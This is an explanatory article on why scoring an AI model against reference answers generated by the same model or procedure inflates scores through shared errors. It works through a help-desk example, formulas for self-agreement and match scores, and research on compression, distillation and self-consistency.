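# Grading an AI system against reference answers that the same procedure produced

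## How a system comes to be graded against its own answers

Developers often test a question-answering AI system by giving it a set of questions and comparing each answer with a stored one that they treat as correct. The stored answer is the *reference answer*, also called the ground truth, the gold answer, the expected output or the answer key. The system's answer is the *tested answer*. The *system under test* is the language model together with its prompt and any documents it receives.

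The *scorer* turns the two answers into a score. The simplest scorer, exact match, awards a point when the two strings are identical, which works for an order number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Longer answers need a less strict scorer. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a paraphrase can still score well. Developers can also give both answers to another language model, a *grader* (often called an "LLM judge"), and ask whether they mean the same thing. None of these scorers has access to the facts, except for what a grader learned about the subject in training. The score therefore measures closeness to the references, and it measures correctness only if the references are correct.

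The source of the references matters. A *generation procedure* is everything used to produce an answer: the model, the prompt, the supplied documents, the sampling settings (which control how much the output varies from run to run) and any later editing. A reference is *self-generated* if the system under test or the same generation procedure produced it. An *independent reference* is one whose errors do not tend to coincide with those of the system under test. A reference written by a person is not necessarily independent. For example, a support employee who learned the product from the same outdated manual that the system reads will get some of the same things wrong.

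A software company, for example, has a help-desk assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts, billing and refunds. Its team has 2,000 questions but no answers to them, so someone runs the questions through the assistant's model and prompt and saves the output in a column named "expected answer". Later, the team runs the assistant on the same questions and reports the share of answers that match. If customers have 14 days to ask for a refund but the model tends to write 30, it probably wrote 30 in the reference and probably writes 30 again in the test, and the scorer counts this *shared error* as a match. The score therefore partly measures *self-agreement*, meaning how often two runs of one procedure match each other, and the team can't tell from the score how many of the matching answers are correct.

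Assistants of this kind usually use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search component finds passages in a collection of documents, such as the company's manuals, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers from those passages rather than only from what it learned in training.

Teams mostly end up in the help-desk team's position because good references are scarce. Pega's *AI Lab* (2026), a research post from the business-software company, explains that automated evaluation mostly needs reference questions and answers, and that a new project has few of them. A team that had some would want to add them immediately to the assistant's document collection, where they would no longer be a fair test of how it handles new questions. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators* adds that builders want to test an agent before real users meet it, and that compliance rules often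 keep them from seeing any of its live conversations.

### References written from the company's documents

Several tools will write a whole test from a company's files. LlamaIndex, a software framework for building RAG systems, gives a worked example in *Benchmarking RAG Pipelines With A LabelledRagDatatset* that starts from the Wikipedia article on the history of San Francisco. The software cuts the article into 13 pieces, and a model writes and answers two questions about each, which yields 26 questions with reference answers. LlamaIndex also records whether a person or a named model wrote each question and each reference answer. All 26 rows of the finished table list gpt-3.5-turbo for both, although the text above the code refers to GPT-4. This mismatch is a good reason to have software keep the record. Four of the rows come from what appears to be the article's bibliography. One of their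 reference answers, to a question about politics and the city's growth, begins "The provided sources offer" and seems to describe the reading list instead of answering the question.

If a team used this test on a RAG system that also runs on gpt-3.5-turbo, the references would be only partly self-generated. The model had the right passage in its prompt when it wrote the reference, whereas the system under test has to find that passage first. A failed search will therefore usually show up as a mismatch, but an error will not if it arises because the model misreads the passage the same way both times or because the passage is out of date.

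Red Hat's *Synthetic data for RAG evaluation* (2026) describes a longer pipeline that needs no manual annotation. The software extracts topics from a document, drafts questions, rewrites them to sound like a user's, answers them from the document, filters out weakly supported pairs, and keeps the passage that each answer needs. Red Hat presents the resulting metrics as free of "proxy judgments from another LLM". That is fair for retrieval, because the source passage of every question is recorded, but harder to accept for the answers, because a model also wrote the reference answers.

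Such a test also covers a limited range of questions. Microsoft warns users of its agent builder, Copilot Studio, in *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent* that questions generated from an agent's own knowledge sources don't help find information gaps. If the help-desk manuals never mention a certain billing problem, the generated questions probably won't cover it.

### Saved outputs as expected answers

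A team whose assistant is already running can more easily use the assistant's past answers as reference answers. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial for its Agent Development Kit, teaches this method with a customer-service agent. The developer poses as a customer, asks for a refund on a damaged order, checks in a log that the agent used the right tools, and saves the conversation as a test case. Google calls the result a "Golden Dataset" and an "answer key".

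The developer then runs the same agent on the same request. The tool calls match perfectly, but the wording differs. Both replies report a $35 refund, yet their ROUGE-1 score is 0.56, just above the tutorial's pass mark of 0.5. The default pass mark in the kit's documentation, ADK's *Why evaluate agents*, is 0.8, so with default settings the unchanged agent would have failed against its own answer. Google says that a test generated from the agent itself "should pass 100%" and attributes any failure to randomness.

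This is sound practice as a regression test, which checks that an update has not broken anything. If a new prompt makes the agent skip the eligibility check before it pays out a refund, the comparison will catch it. The test cannot show whether the agent was right to begin with, so that judgment depends entirely on the developer who read the log before saving it.

That reading is hard to maintain when software saves the records automatically. Datadog's *Datasets*, documentation from a company that sells monitoring software, defines the expected output of a test record as "the ideal answer that the agent should output", or ground truth, and in the next sentence suggests storing the app's actual output in the same field. Datadog's customers can also set a rule that automatically copies a percentage of matching live traffic, such as 10%, into a dataset, up to 20,000 records.

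*Run backtests on a new version of an agent*, by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, shows how to turn the last day's live runs into a dataset. Setting the option `include_outputs` to true would store the old agent's answers as "reference/ground truth", so the new version would be graded against them. The example leaves the option off, and LangChain advises teams without definitive answers to label outputs by hand or use scorers that need no reference. Langfuse's *Datasets* describes a better way to use live runs, in which the team picks cases where the application performed badly and an expert supplies the answer it should have given.

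### The unmodified model as the standard

Researchers who make a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision (*quantization*) or shortening its input, compare its answers with those it gave before the change to see whether it still behaves the same way. Accuracy alone can miss a difference. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression makes some answers flip from correct to incorrect and others from incorrect to correct in similar proportion, so accuracy barely changes even though users get a noticeably different model.

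*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tests Selective Context, a method that deletes the parts of an input that a smaller language model finds most predictable. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models summarised documents, answered questions and continued conversations from the shortened text, and their answers from the full text served as the references. With random sampling switched on, the models averaged 0.571 on ROUGE-1 when they had the full text both times, and 0.449 when half the text was removed. The paper usefully reports the 0.571, which shows how much the wording varies even when the input stays the same. But both scores measure similarity to the full-text answer, whether or not that answer is right, so if GPT-4 misread a news article in full, repeating the mistake from the shortened version raised its score.

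It is easy to slide from closeness to quality. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) compared the text of quantized models with that of their full-precision originals and found a BERTScore of 0.93 for models with 70 and 405 billion parameters and 0.92 for those with 8 billion. From such similarities the paper concludes that quantized models "generate high-quality outputs across all sizes and schemes". That follows only if the originals' text was of high quality, which this comparison cannot show. (The paper reports accuracy on benchmarks separately.)

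A grader's instructions can contain the same assumption. *KV-CoRE* (2026), a study of how far one can compress the working memory that a model builds up as it reads, includes a prompt for comparing a compressed model's answer with the original's. The grader is told to award a point when the two are "equally poor or equally failed", even if both contain severe hallucinations (invented facts), but to withhold it if the compressed model's answer is empty, nonsensical or off topic. If both models gave the same fluent, relevant but wrong answer, it would probably still earn the point.

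In *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026) used medical multiple-choice questions and reported accuracy against the official answers separately from agreement with the full-precision model. They stated that their aim was to preserve the full-precision model's behaviour rather than to raise accuracy. Their method also uses the full-precision model's written explanations to tune the quantized version, but they excluded every example in which the full-precision model had picked the wrong option, so as not to preserve its mistakes.

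### Drafts that experts edit

Writing a reference from scratch takes time, so experts often start from a machine's draft. *Aci-bench* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) contains 207 role-played conversations between doctors and patients, each with a clinical note. An automatic system drafted the notes, and domain experts such as medical scribes and physicians checked and rewrote them. The material began as marketing demonstrations, made under time pressure and with less review, so annotators went through it again, corrected errors such as inconsistent values, and marked statements with no basis in the conversation for removal. This is much more than light editing. The notes would count as even partly self-generated only in a test of the system that drafted them or a closely related one. Such a system could still benefit from any of the draft that remained.

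Lighter editing is now part of ordinary medical work. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) examines notes that an AI system drafts from a consultation and a clinician then finalises in the patient's record. If a hospital tested the same drafting tool against finished notes from its records, it would be comparing the tool's output with the tool's own earlier text plus corrections. In Evidently AI's *RAG evaluation dataset*, software similarly generates questions and "ground truth answers" from an uploaded file, which the user can edit before saving but doesn't have to.

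### Contamination and self-preference

People easily confuse self-generated references with *training-data contamination*, in which test questions, perhaps with their answers, end up in the data from which a model learned. A contaminated model can recite what it has seen. The help-desk assistant can score well without having seen any of its 2,000 questions before, because its own procedure wrote the answer key. Fresh questions therefore help against contamination but not against a self-generated key. To guard against contamination, Li and colleagues used only documents dated after March 2023 and model versions released before the 30th of that month, but they then let those same models write the references. A benchmark with careful human answers can still cause contamination if it leaks into the next year's training data.

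*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It is a separate problem from shared error because it requires a grader that exercises judgment, while a shared error counts as a match even under exact-match scoring. A grader can also favour its own text when the references are independent or when there are none. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) defines one effect in which a generated test set favours the model that generated it, and another in which an evaluating model overrates its own output. *Silencer* (2025) also separates the two, attributing the grader's bias mainly to a preference for its own content and the test writer's bias to several more intricate causes.

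Both papers use "self-bias" on either side of that line. It is clearer to keep *self-bias* for the advantage a model gains when the test consists of material it produced, and *self-preference* for graders. The two can occur together, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* raises the possibility that they compound. If the help-desk team used the assistant's own model to decide which answers match, the evaluation would be exposed to both.

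## What a score against self-generated references measures

Suppose a customer asks the help-desk assistant how long they have to request a refund. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its answer can change from run to run. Write p(y) for the probability that it gives the answer y. Its accuracy on this question is the probability of the true answer, 14 days. If the team runs the question once to make the reference and once more for the test, both runs give the answer y with probability p(y) × p(y). Adding this up over all possible answers gives the probability of a match:

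self-agreement = Σ p(y)²

This sum doesn't depend on which answer is true. If the assistant writes "14 days", the correct answer, 90% of the time and "30 days" the other 10%, it agrees with itself with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Swapping the two percentages leaves self-agreement at 0.82 but lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%.

Self-agreement can also be lower than accuracy. The assistant that is right 90% of the time scores 0.82, because a correct answer is marked wrong whenever the reference is wrong. If the assistant has only one possible wrong answer and its accuracy is a, self-agreement is a² + (1 − a)², which exceeds a only when a is below one half. More generally, Σ p(y)² can't exceed the probability of the most likely answer. So on a single question, self-agreement overstates accuracy only if the assistant is more likely to give some particular wrong answer than the right one.

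Many teams switch off the randomness, so that the model always takes its most likely next word. If the input is identical and the software returns the same text each time, one answer has probability 1 and self-agreement is 100%. The assistant would then get full marks on all 2,000 questions even if every answer were wrong.

Self-agreement does equal accuracy under a certain condition. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that two networks trained separately on the same data disagree, on average, exactly as often as they err, if the group of such networks is *calibrated*. Roughly, this means that when the group gives an answer 70% probability, that answer is right 70% of the time. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, simplified the argument. They call Σ p(y)² the "predicted accuracy", because it is the accuracy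 a model would have if the truth followed the model's own probabilities. In their example, class A is correct 70% of the time and class B 30%, but the model picks A with probability 0.2 and B with 0.8. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and its predicted accuracy is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68.

Kirsch and Gal also point out that the method is circular in practice. A team needs the correct answers to new questions to check that a model is calibrated on them, and if it had those answers, it wouldn't need the method. The team also can't carry over a calibration result from easier data, because Kirsch and Gal found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more.

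### The help-desk assistant's 88%

Now suppose that 70% of the team's questions are easy for the assistant and 30% are hard. It answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time. On a hard question it is right 10% of the time and otherwise repeats one particular wrong answer, such as the 30-day refund period. Its accuracy over the whole test is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695.

On an easy question, two runs match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, if we assume that its rare slips also take a single form. (If they never coincide, the figure is 0.9025, which makes no practical difference.) On a hard question they match with probability 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.82. Overall self-agreement is

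0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.8795.

The team would report 88% for an assistant that is right 69.5% of the time. Of the 2,000 questions, the tested answer and the reference are both right on about 1,270 and make the same error on about 490. They differ on the remaining 240 or so, and the tested answer is correct in half of those.

This also undermines the usual way of debugging, which is to read the answers that failed. Here, a developer would read about 240 failed pairs of answers, and in half of them the tested answer is correct. The developer would miss the 490 shared errors because they passed.

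### A formula for the score

The same reasoning works when the references come from somewhere else. Let a be the accuracy of the system under test and r the accuracy of the references. If being right on one side had nothing to do with being right on the other, both would be right on a share ar of the questions. Usually the two are related. Let c be the amount by which the share of questions that both get right exceeds ar (this is the covariance of correctness). Since a and r are fixed, every extra question that both get right implies an extra one that both get wrong, so the share that both get wrong is (1 − a)(1 − r) + c. Finally, let m be the probability that the answers coincide when both are wrong. Then

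score = ar + c + m[(1 − a)(1 − r) + c].

The formula assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the scorer recognises it in any wording. Two correct answers then always match, and a correct answer never matches a wrong one.

It is easier to see what goes wrong in another arrangement of the same terms:

score = accuracy + shared errors − right answers marked wrong.

For the help-desk assistant, the score is 0.695 + 0.245 − 0.060 = 0.880. If the references are perfect, both corrections are zero and the score equals the accuracy.

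| Case | a | r | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect references | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | any | 0.70 |
| Independent errors, four options | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.52 |
| Help-desk assistant against itself | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.152 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Fully shared errors | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1 | 1.00 |

Bad references can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. With a = r = 0.7, independent errors and m = 1/3, the score is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, which is 18 points below the true accuracy. If the errors are fully shared, c reaches its maximum of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, every wrong answer has a matching wrong reference, and the score is 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00. The system and the references are each 70% accurate in both cases, so a reader who knows only that the references are "70% accurate" can't tell whether the errors are independent, partly shared or fully shared.

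For two separate runs of one procedure, c is the variance, from question to question, of the procedure's chance of being right. The random choices in one run have no effect on the other, but c is still above zero because some questions are harder for the assistant than others, and the same ones are hard in both runs. In the help-desk example, c is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.10)² = 0.152. Generating the references with a new random seed, or on a different day, doesn't change c.

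The value of m depends on the type of question and on the model. If two answers to a four-option question are both wrong and each is picked at random from the three wrong options, they match one time in three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this as its chance level, and real pairs of models can far exceed it. Random errors in free text would almost never match, but a model's errors aren't random.

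Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the probability that two wrong answers from one model to the same problem match, which is very close to m for a model against itself. (Althoubi's average weights all problems equally, whereas m gives more weight to problems that the model often gets wrong.) The main comparison used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can be run with or without reasoning before it answers, on five benchmarks, with eight answers to every problem. The probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger size, it rose from 30% to 49% on open-ended mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on graduate-level science questions with four options.

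The result suggests that when a reasoning model makes a mistake in a reference, a second run has a good chance of making the same one. It does not establish that reasoning models are worse at grading themselves. With reasoning on, the problems on which Qwen3 got fewer than half its answers right were also 2.7 times rarer, so m went up while the number of errors went down.

### Comparing two systems

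A team could live with an inflated score if it still put systems in the right order. Suppose a vendor offers the help-desk team a replacement that is right on 80% of the questions, with errors independent of the current assistant's. The team tests it against the references it already has, which the current assistant wrote. With m = 1/3 the replacement scores

0.8 × 0.695 + (0.2 × 0.305)/3 = 0.576,

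or 58%, against 88% for the assistant it should replace. The team would keep the worse system and believe that it had won by 30 points.

Independent errors are an extreme assumption, because two systems often fail on the same questions. But the reversal also holds at the opposite extreme, where the replacement is right whenever the reference is right, so that all its errors fall on questions the reference also gets wrong. The replacement then scores 0.695 + 0.2m, which is 76% for m = 1/3. To match the current assistant's score, it would have to repeat the assistant's mistake in more than nine out of ten of its errors. It scores lower because the scorer marks its correct answers as failures when the reference is wrong.

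Adding more questions does not correct the score. With 2,000 questions, sampling error gives the assistant's 88% a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 percentage points either way. With 8,000 questions, the interval shrinks to 0.7 points but is still centred on 88%, and the accuracy of 69.5% lies far outside it in both cases. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions entered the test and how the random runs came out. *Silencer*, which measured the self-bias of generated benchmarks, reports a similar pattern for tests pooled from several models, where self-bias stayed at about 0.021 as the size per subtask grew from 50 to 200 questions.

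### The self-labelling proof

An appendix to *Silencer* contains a short proof about models that write their own labels, meaning reference answers. Take T models and one question, and write pᵢ(y) for the probability that model i gives the answer y. If each model is scored against a label of its own, the average score is

E₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y)².

Now let every model label the question for every model, and average over all T² pairs:

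E₂ = (1/T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y pᵢ(y) pⱼ(y).

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

E₁ − E₂ = (1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]².

A sum of squares can't be negative, so E₁ is at least as large as E₂. The two are equal only if each answer has the same probability under every model. The average in E₂ includes the pairs in which a model labels for itself. Excluding them would multiply the gap by T/(T − 1), which doubles it for two models.

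For example, suppose the current assistant answers the refund question with "30 days" 90% of the time and "14 days" 10%, and a second model answers "30 days" 20% of the time and "14 days" 80%. Against their own labels, they score 0.82 and 0.68, an average of 0.75. Against each other's labels, both score 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The proof shows that for any two models that differ, the average score against their own labels is higher than the score against each other's.

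The appendix's heading, "Self-Labeling Inflates Expected Accuracy", overstates the result, partly because the result is an average over models. A particular model can score lower against its own labels than against another model's. Suppose one model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 40%, while a second model is always right. The weaker model scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 against itself and 0.60 against the stronger one. The average still favours self-labelling, but only because the stronger model scores 1.00 against itself and 0.60 against the weaker one.

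The proof's other limitation, which matters more for judging an evaluation, is that it doesn't involve the correct answer. It compares two kinds of machine-made label, so it can't establish that either score is above the accuracy. In the example just given, the weaker model's score of 0.52 against itself is below its accuracy of 0.60. Whether self-labelling inflates a score relative to the truth depends on how often the model prefers a wrong answer, which someone has to measure.

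### The same result for similarity scores

Scorers for longer answers often measure how similar the answer is to the reference. A common one converts each text into an *embedding*, a vector (list of numbers) that represents its meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The self-labelling result also holds for any similarity that is *positive-definite*, meaning that every text can be represented as a vector so that the similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors. Cosine similarity is positive-definite because it is the dot product of two embeddings scaled to length one.

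The extension relies on a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference that any function from a chosen class can show between its average over one distribution and its average over the other. Each positive-definite similarity k comes with its own class of functions, and for that class they derive a formula that needs only average similarities:

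MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two answers from one system, y and y′ are two answers from another, and E stands for the average over random draws. Dividing by two gives

average self-similarity − cross-similarity = ½ MMD²,

where the average self-similarity is the mean of the two systems' own figures. A square can't be negative, so two systems scored against their own outputs do at least as well, on average, as when each is scored against the other's. For the cosine there is a simple picture of this. Average all of a system's scaled embeddings for a question into a single point, and do the same for the other system. The MMD is the straight-line distance between the two points.

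*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats exact match as a special case of similarity, equal to 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise. The squared discrepancy between two systems is then Σ [p(y) − q(y)]², where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that each system produces text y. Half of this is the difference between the two models' average score under self-labelling, where each is graded against its own references, and under pure cross-labelling, where each is graded against the other's.

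A small gap under a similarity score can mean that the score barely penalizes errors. Suppose the sentences "You have 14 days to request a refund" and "You have 30 days to request a refund" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, because they differ in only one number. The two models from the refund example then average 0.975 against their own answers and 0.926 against each other's. The gap shrinks from 0.49 to 0.049 only because an answer with the wrong refund period now scores 0.9.

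The limits of the original proof apply here too, since the result is an average over two systems and does not involve a true answer. The identity also does not cover every scorer. BERTScore matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, so its similarity is not necessarily positive-definite, and a grader's verdict may depend on which answer it reads first.

### What self-agreement is good for

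Some questions are about sameness, and for those a system's own earlier output is the right thing to compare with.

#### Checking an update

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of high-value test cases that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or most of the documents change. New outputs are compared with earlier ones to find broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, and the text doesn't have to be identical.

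For this purpose, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system should answer a request and when it should pass it on, uses the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or escalating to a person. A change may be an improvement, but somebody should read the requests where it occurs. The statistic misses changes within one type of outcome. If the old version answered "14 days" and the new one answers "30 days", both answered, so *RADE* also checks correctness separately.

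An update can also change the form of an answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial across versions of Anthropic's Claude models in which one version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python and another wrapped its output in extra metadata.

The team needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If two runs of the current help-desk assistant match on 88% of questions, a match rate of 87% after an update is no cause for alarm, but it would be worrying if the runs normally matched on every question. The MMD already includes this baseline, because it compares the similarity between two systems' answers with the similarity among each system's own answers.

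Gao and colleagues used it to test whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models were serving the models Meta had published. They collected an average of 10 samples per prompt and measured similarity by counting the positions at which two texts had the same token (a word or piece of a word). In simulations, the median chance of detecting an altered model, such as a quantized or watermarked one, was 77.4%. They tested 31 commercial services in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the published model. The test doesn't require a correct answer to any prompt, but it can't show whether an altered service is less accurate.

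#### Judging a copy

The same reasoning applies to compression. Dutta and colleagues separate *capability metrics*, such as accuracy, from *distance metrics*, which measure how far a compressed model has moved from the original, and they argue that distance metrics are the better way to judge a model meant to replace the original. One distance metric is the share of answers that flip, described earlier, which reached 13.6% across the six quantization schemes they compared.

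They also explain why the flips roughly cancel out. When a model answers wrongly, its preferred option usually has a smaller lead over the runner-up, so a slight disturbance is more likely to change the answer. In one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 13.2% of the original model's wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones.

A measure of distance leaves out direction. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express this in a formula for a test of N questions. Let V be the number of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and f the fraction of those on which it is the copy. Then

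copy's score = original's score + V(2f − 1)/N.

If 100 of 1,000 questions change and half the changes are improvements, the score stays the same. If only 30 are improvements, it falls by 4 percentage points.

One study tested how well distance from the original model predicts quality in 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model. It measured distance by how much each version's next-word probabilities differed from the original's. Across all 28, versions farther from the original tended to have lower benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.72), but among the 17 closest versions the correlation was zero. A second model showed much the same pattern. Closeness to the original is therefore useful for spotting a copy that compression has ruined, but not for choosing among several good copies.

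In *distillation*, a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher's outputs, but the student's agreement with its teacher can come from general accuracy as well as from copying. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) measures fidelity as the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, because both are usually right. The study therefore trains a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher just as often, the first student's agreement comes from general accuracy rather than copying. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee a good student. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a student's agreement with its teacher correlated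 only weakly with its performance, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

#### Repeated sampling as a sign of confidence

Developers also use self-agreement to decide which answers to trust. They run a question several times and take the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*, and they often treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) explains that the method assumes several lines of reasoning lead to the one correct answer while wrong answers vary. This assumption requires m, as defined above, to be small.

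Agreement among a model's answers is some evidence that they are right. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three small open models on questions about companies' financial reports. For each model, it drew eight more answers to every question the model had got wrong and to a random sample of those it had got right, then weighted the sample to represent all the right answers. Qwen3-8B was 69.9% accurate, about the same as the imaginary help-desk assistant, and it was unanimous on 82% of its answers. Answers that were both unanimous and wrong made up 19% of the total. By these figures, about 77% of the unanimous answers were right, compared with about 38% of the others. Agreement can therefore help in choosing which answers to check first, but nearly a quarter of the unanimous answers were still wrong.

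Agreement can be a much weaker hint of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its majority answer, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, agreement was lower, at 82%, and the majority answer was right slightly more often, at 52%. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness for every model and benchmark, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

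The method fails on errors that a model repeats from sample to sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if the model's standard answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested a detector that flags answers whose meaning varies between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

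Two samples agree with probability Σ p(y)², which depends on how probable each answer is, not on whether it is correct. A wrong answer with probability 0.95 therefore produces the same agreement as a right one, and drawing more samples only measures that agreement more precisely. On the help-desk assistant's hard questions, about 18 of 20 samples will give the same wrong answer, and on its easy ones about 19 of 20 will give the right answer, so no threshold on agreement can reliably separate the two cases.

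Taking a majority vote to improve the references makes the inflation worse. If the team used the most common of five answers as each reference, the references would be right almost every time for easy questions, but less than 1% of the time for hard ones, down from 10%. Overall, the references would improve from 69.5% to about 70% correct. The assistant's score against them would rise from 88% to 93%, though its accuracy would still be 69.5%.

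## Listing what the tested answers and the references share

The match formula depends on how often the two sides fail on the same questions and how often their wrong answers coincide. A team without correct answers can't measure either, but it can write down how it produced each side. The more the two procedures have in common, the more shared errors it should expect. For the help-desk assistant, the record might look like this:

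| | Tested answers | Reference answers | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor's model, March version | Vendor's model, March version | Everything |
| Prompt | Help-desk prompt, version 12 | Help-desk prompt, version 12 | Everything |
| Supplied documents | Passages that the search finds in the manuals | Passages from the same manuals | Everything, including outdated pages |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, new seed for each question | Temperature 0.7, new seed for each question | The settings, but not the random draws |
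| Post-processing | Script removes the greeting | Script removes the greeting | Everything |
| Human editing | None | None | Nobody checked either side |
| Author of the questions | Customers | Customers | No model wrote the questions |

Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and a seed is the number that starts the random draws. The two columns differ only in those draws. Only the last row is reassuring, because the questions came from real customers and so at least cover what customers ask.

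The entries need to be exact. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, changed their prompts partway through a large experiment, and their run records didn't note which version each run used. They had to infer the version from the prompt lengths, which differed by about 80 tokens. A team that finds an old column of "expected answers" may have no such clue, in which case it should write "unknown" in the table and treat the entry as shared.

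Documents have their own row because a missing document can make unrelated models fail together. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models questions without supporting documents. Two of the hardest questions concerned a specific administrative resolution that the prompt didn't include. One model got one of them right, and no model got the other right.

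The reference run and the test run may also share random seeds. If they do, they use the same random draws, and the second run may simply reproduce the first. A seed shared across questions within one run can also link their answers. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had small open models answer the same benchmark questions up to 100 times. When every answer had its own seed, Ali found no sign that groups of questions tended to be right or wrong together. Such groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed, because one random number could favour the same answer letter in many questions at once. Ali therefore recommends a separate seed for each answer.

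The list needs more rows when the assistant acts as an agent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing complete configurations, including memory, tools and interaction history.

### The same model and the same prompt

In the most extreme case, the reference is a stored copy of the tested answer. This can happen if a cache returns the saved text instead of calling the model again, or if a team copies logged answers into the reference column and then scores the same log. The reference then contains every error in the tested answer, so the score is 100%.

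If the team runs the same prompt again, the answer's wording may change, but most of its error usually remains. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of +2.

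The analysis divided each error into the model's general tendency to guess high or low, its average error on that question, and a remainder that changes from one answer to the next. For the median model, the average error on the question accounted for 91% of the variation, so the errors of two answers from one model to the same question correlated at 0.91. For answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.59.

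A rerun with a single version of the prompts gave almost the same figures. On 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.56. They were lower, at 0.73 and 0.37, on a set of only 15 questions about counting objects in containers.

Changing the sampling settings doesn't help much. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models, which more than quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the error of a ten-answer average by at most about 1%. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% they calculated for answers that scatter evenly around the truth.

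They also let copies of one model see each other's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, the spread of answers within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the average errors on individual questions were as large as before. If a help-desk team had five copies of its assistant discuss each reference, the copies would probably agree more without making the references much more accurate.

These models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so the 0.91 figure may not apply to a current frontier model.

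### The same model with another prompt

A team may hope to make its references independent of the tested answers by giving the same model a different prompt, such as one telling it to act as a careful expert. Little published work directly tests how the prompt alone affects shared errors, and the nearest evidence comes from experiments with other aims. A direct test would count how often one model's wrong answers match under two different prompts, then compare that with the count when one prompt is run twice.

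The accidental prompt change in the Fermi study provides some of the most useful evidence. The old prompt asked for a quick estimate with brief reasoning, and the new one told the model to break the quantity into factors and check the units. In the six models that ran both, the average error fell from 2.53 to 2.34 powers of ten. Differences between runs, which the researchers attribute to the prompt versions, accounted for up to 11% of the variation in error. A model's errors still depended mostly on the question.

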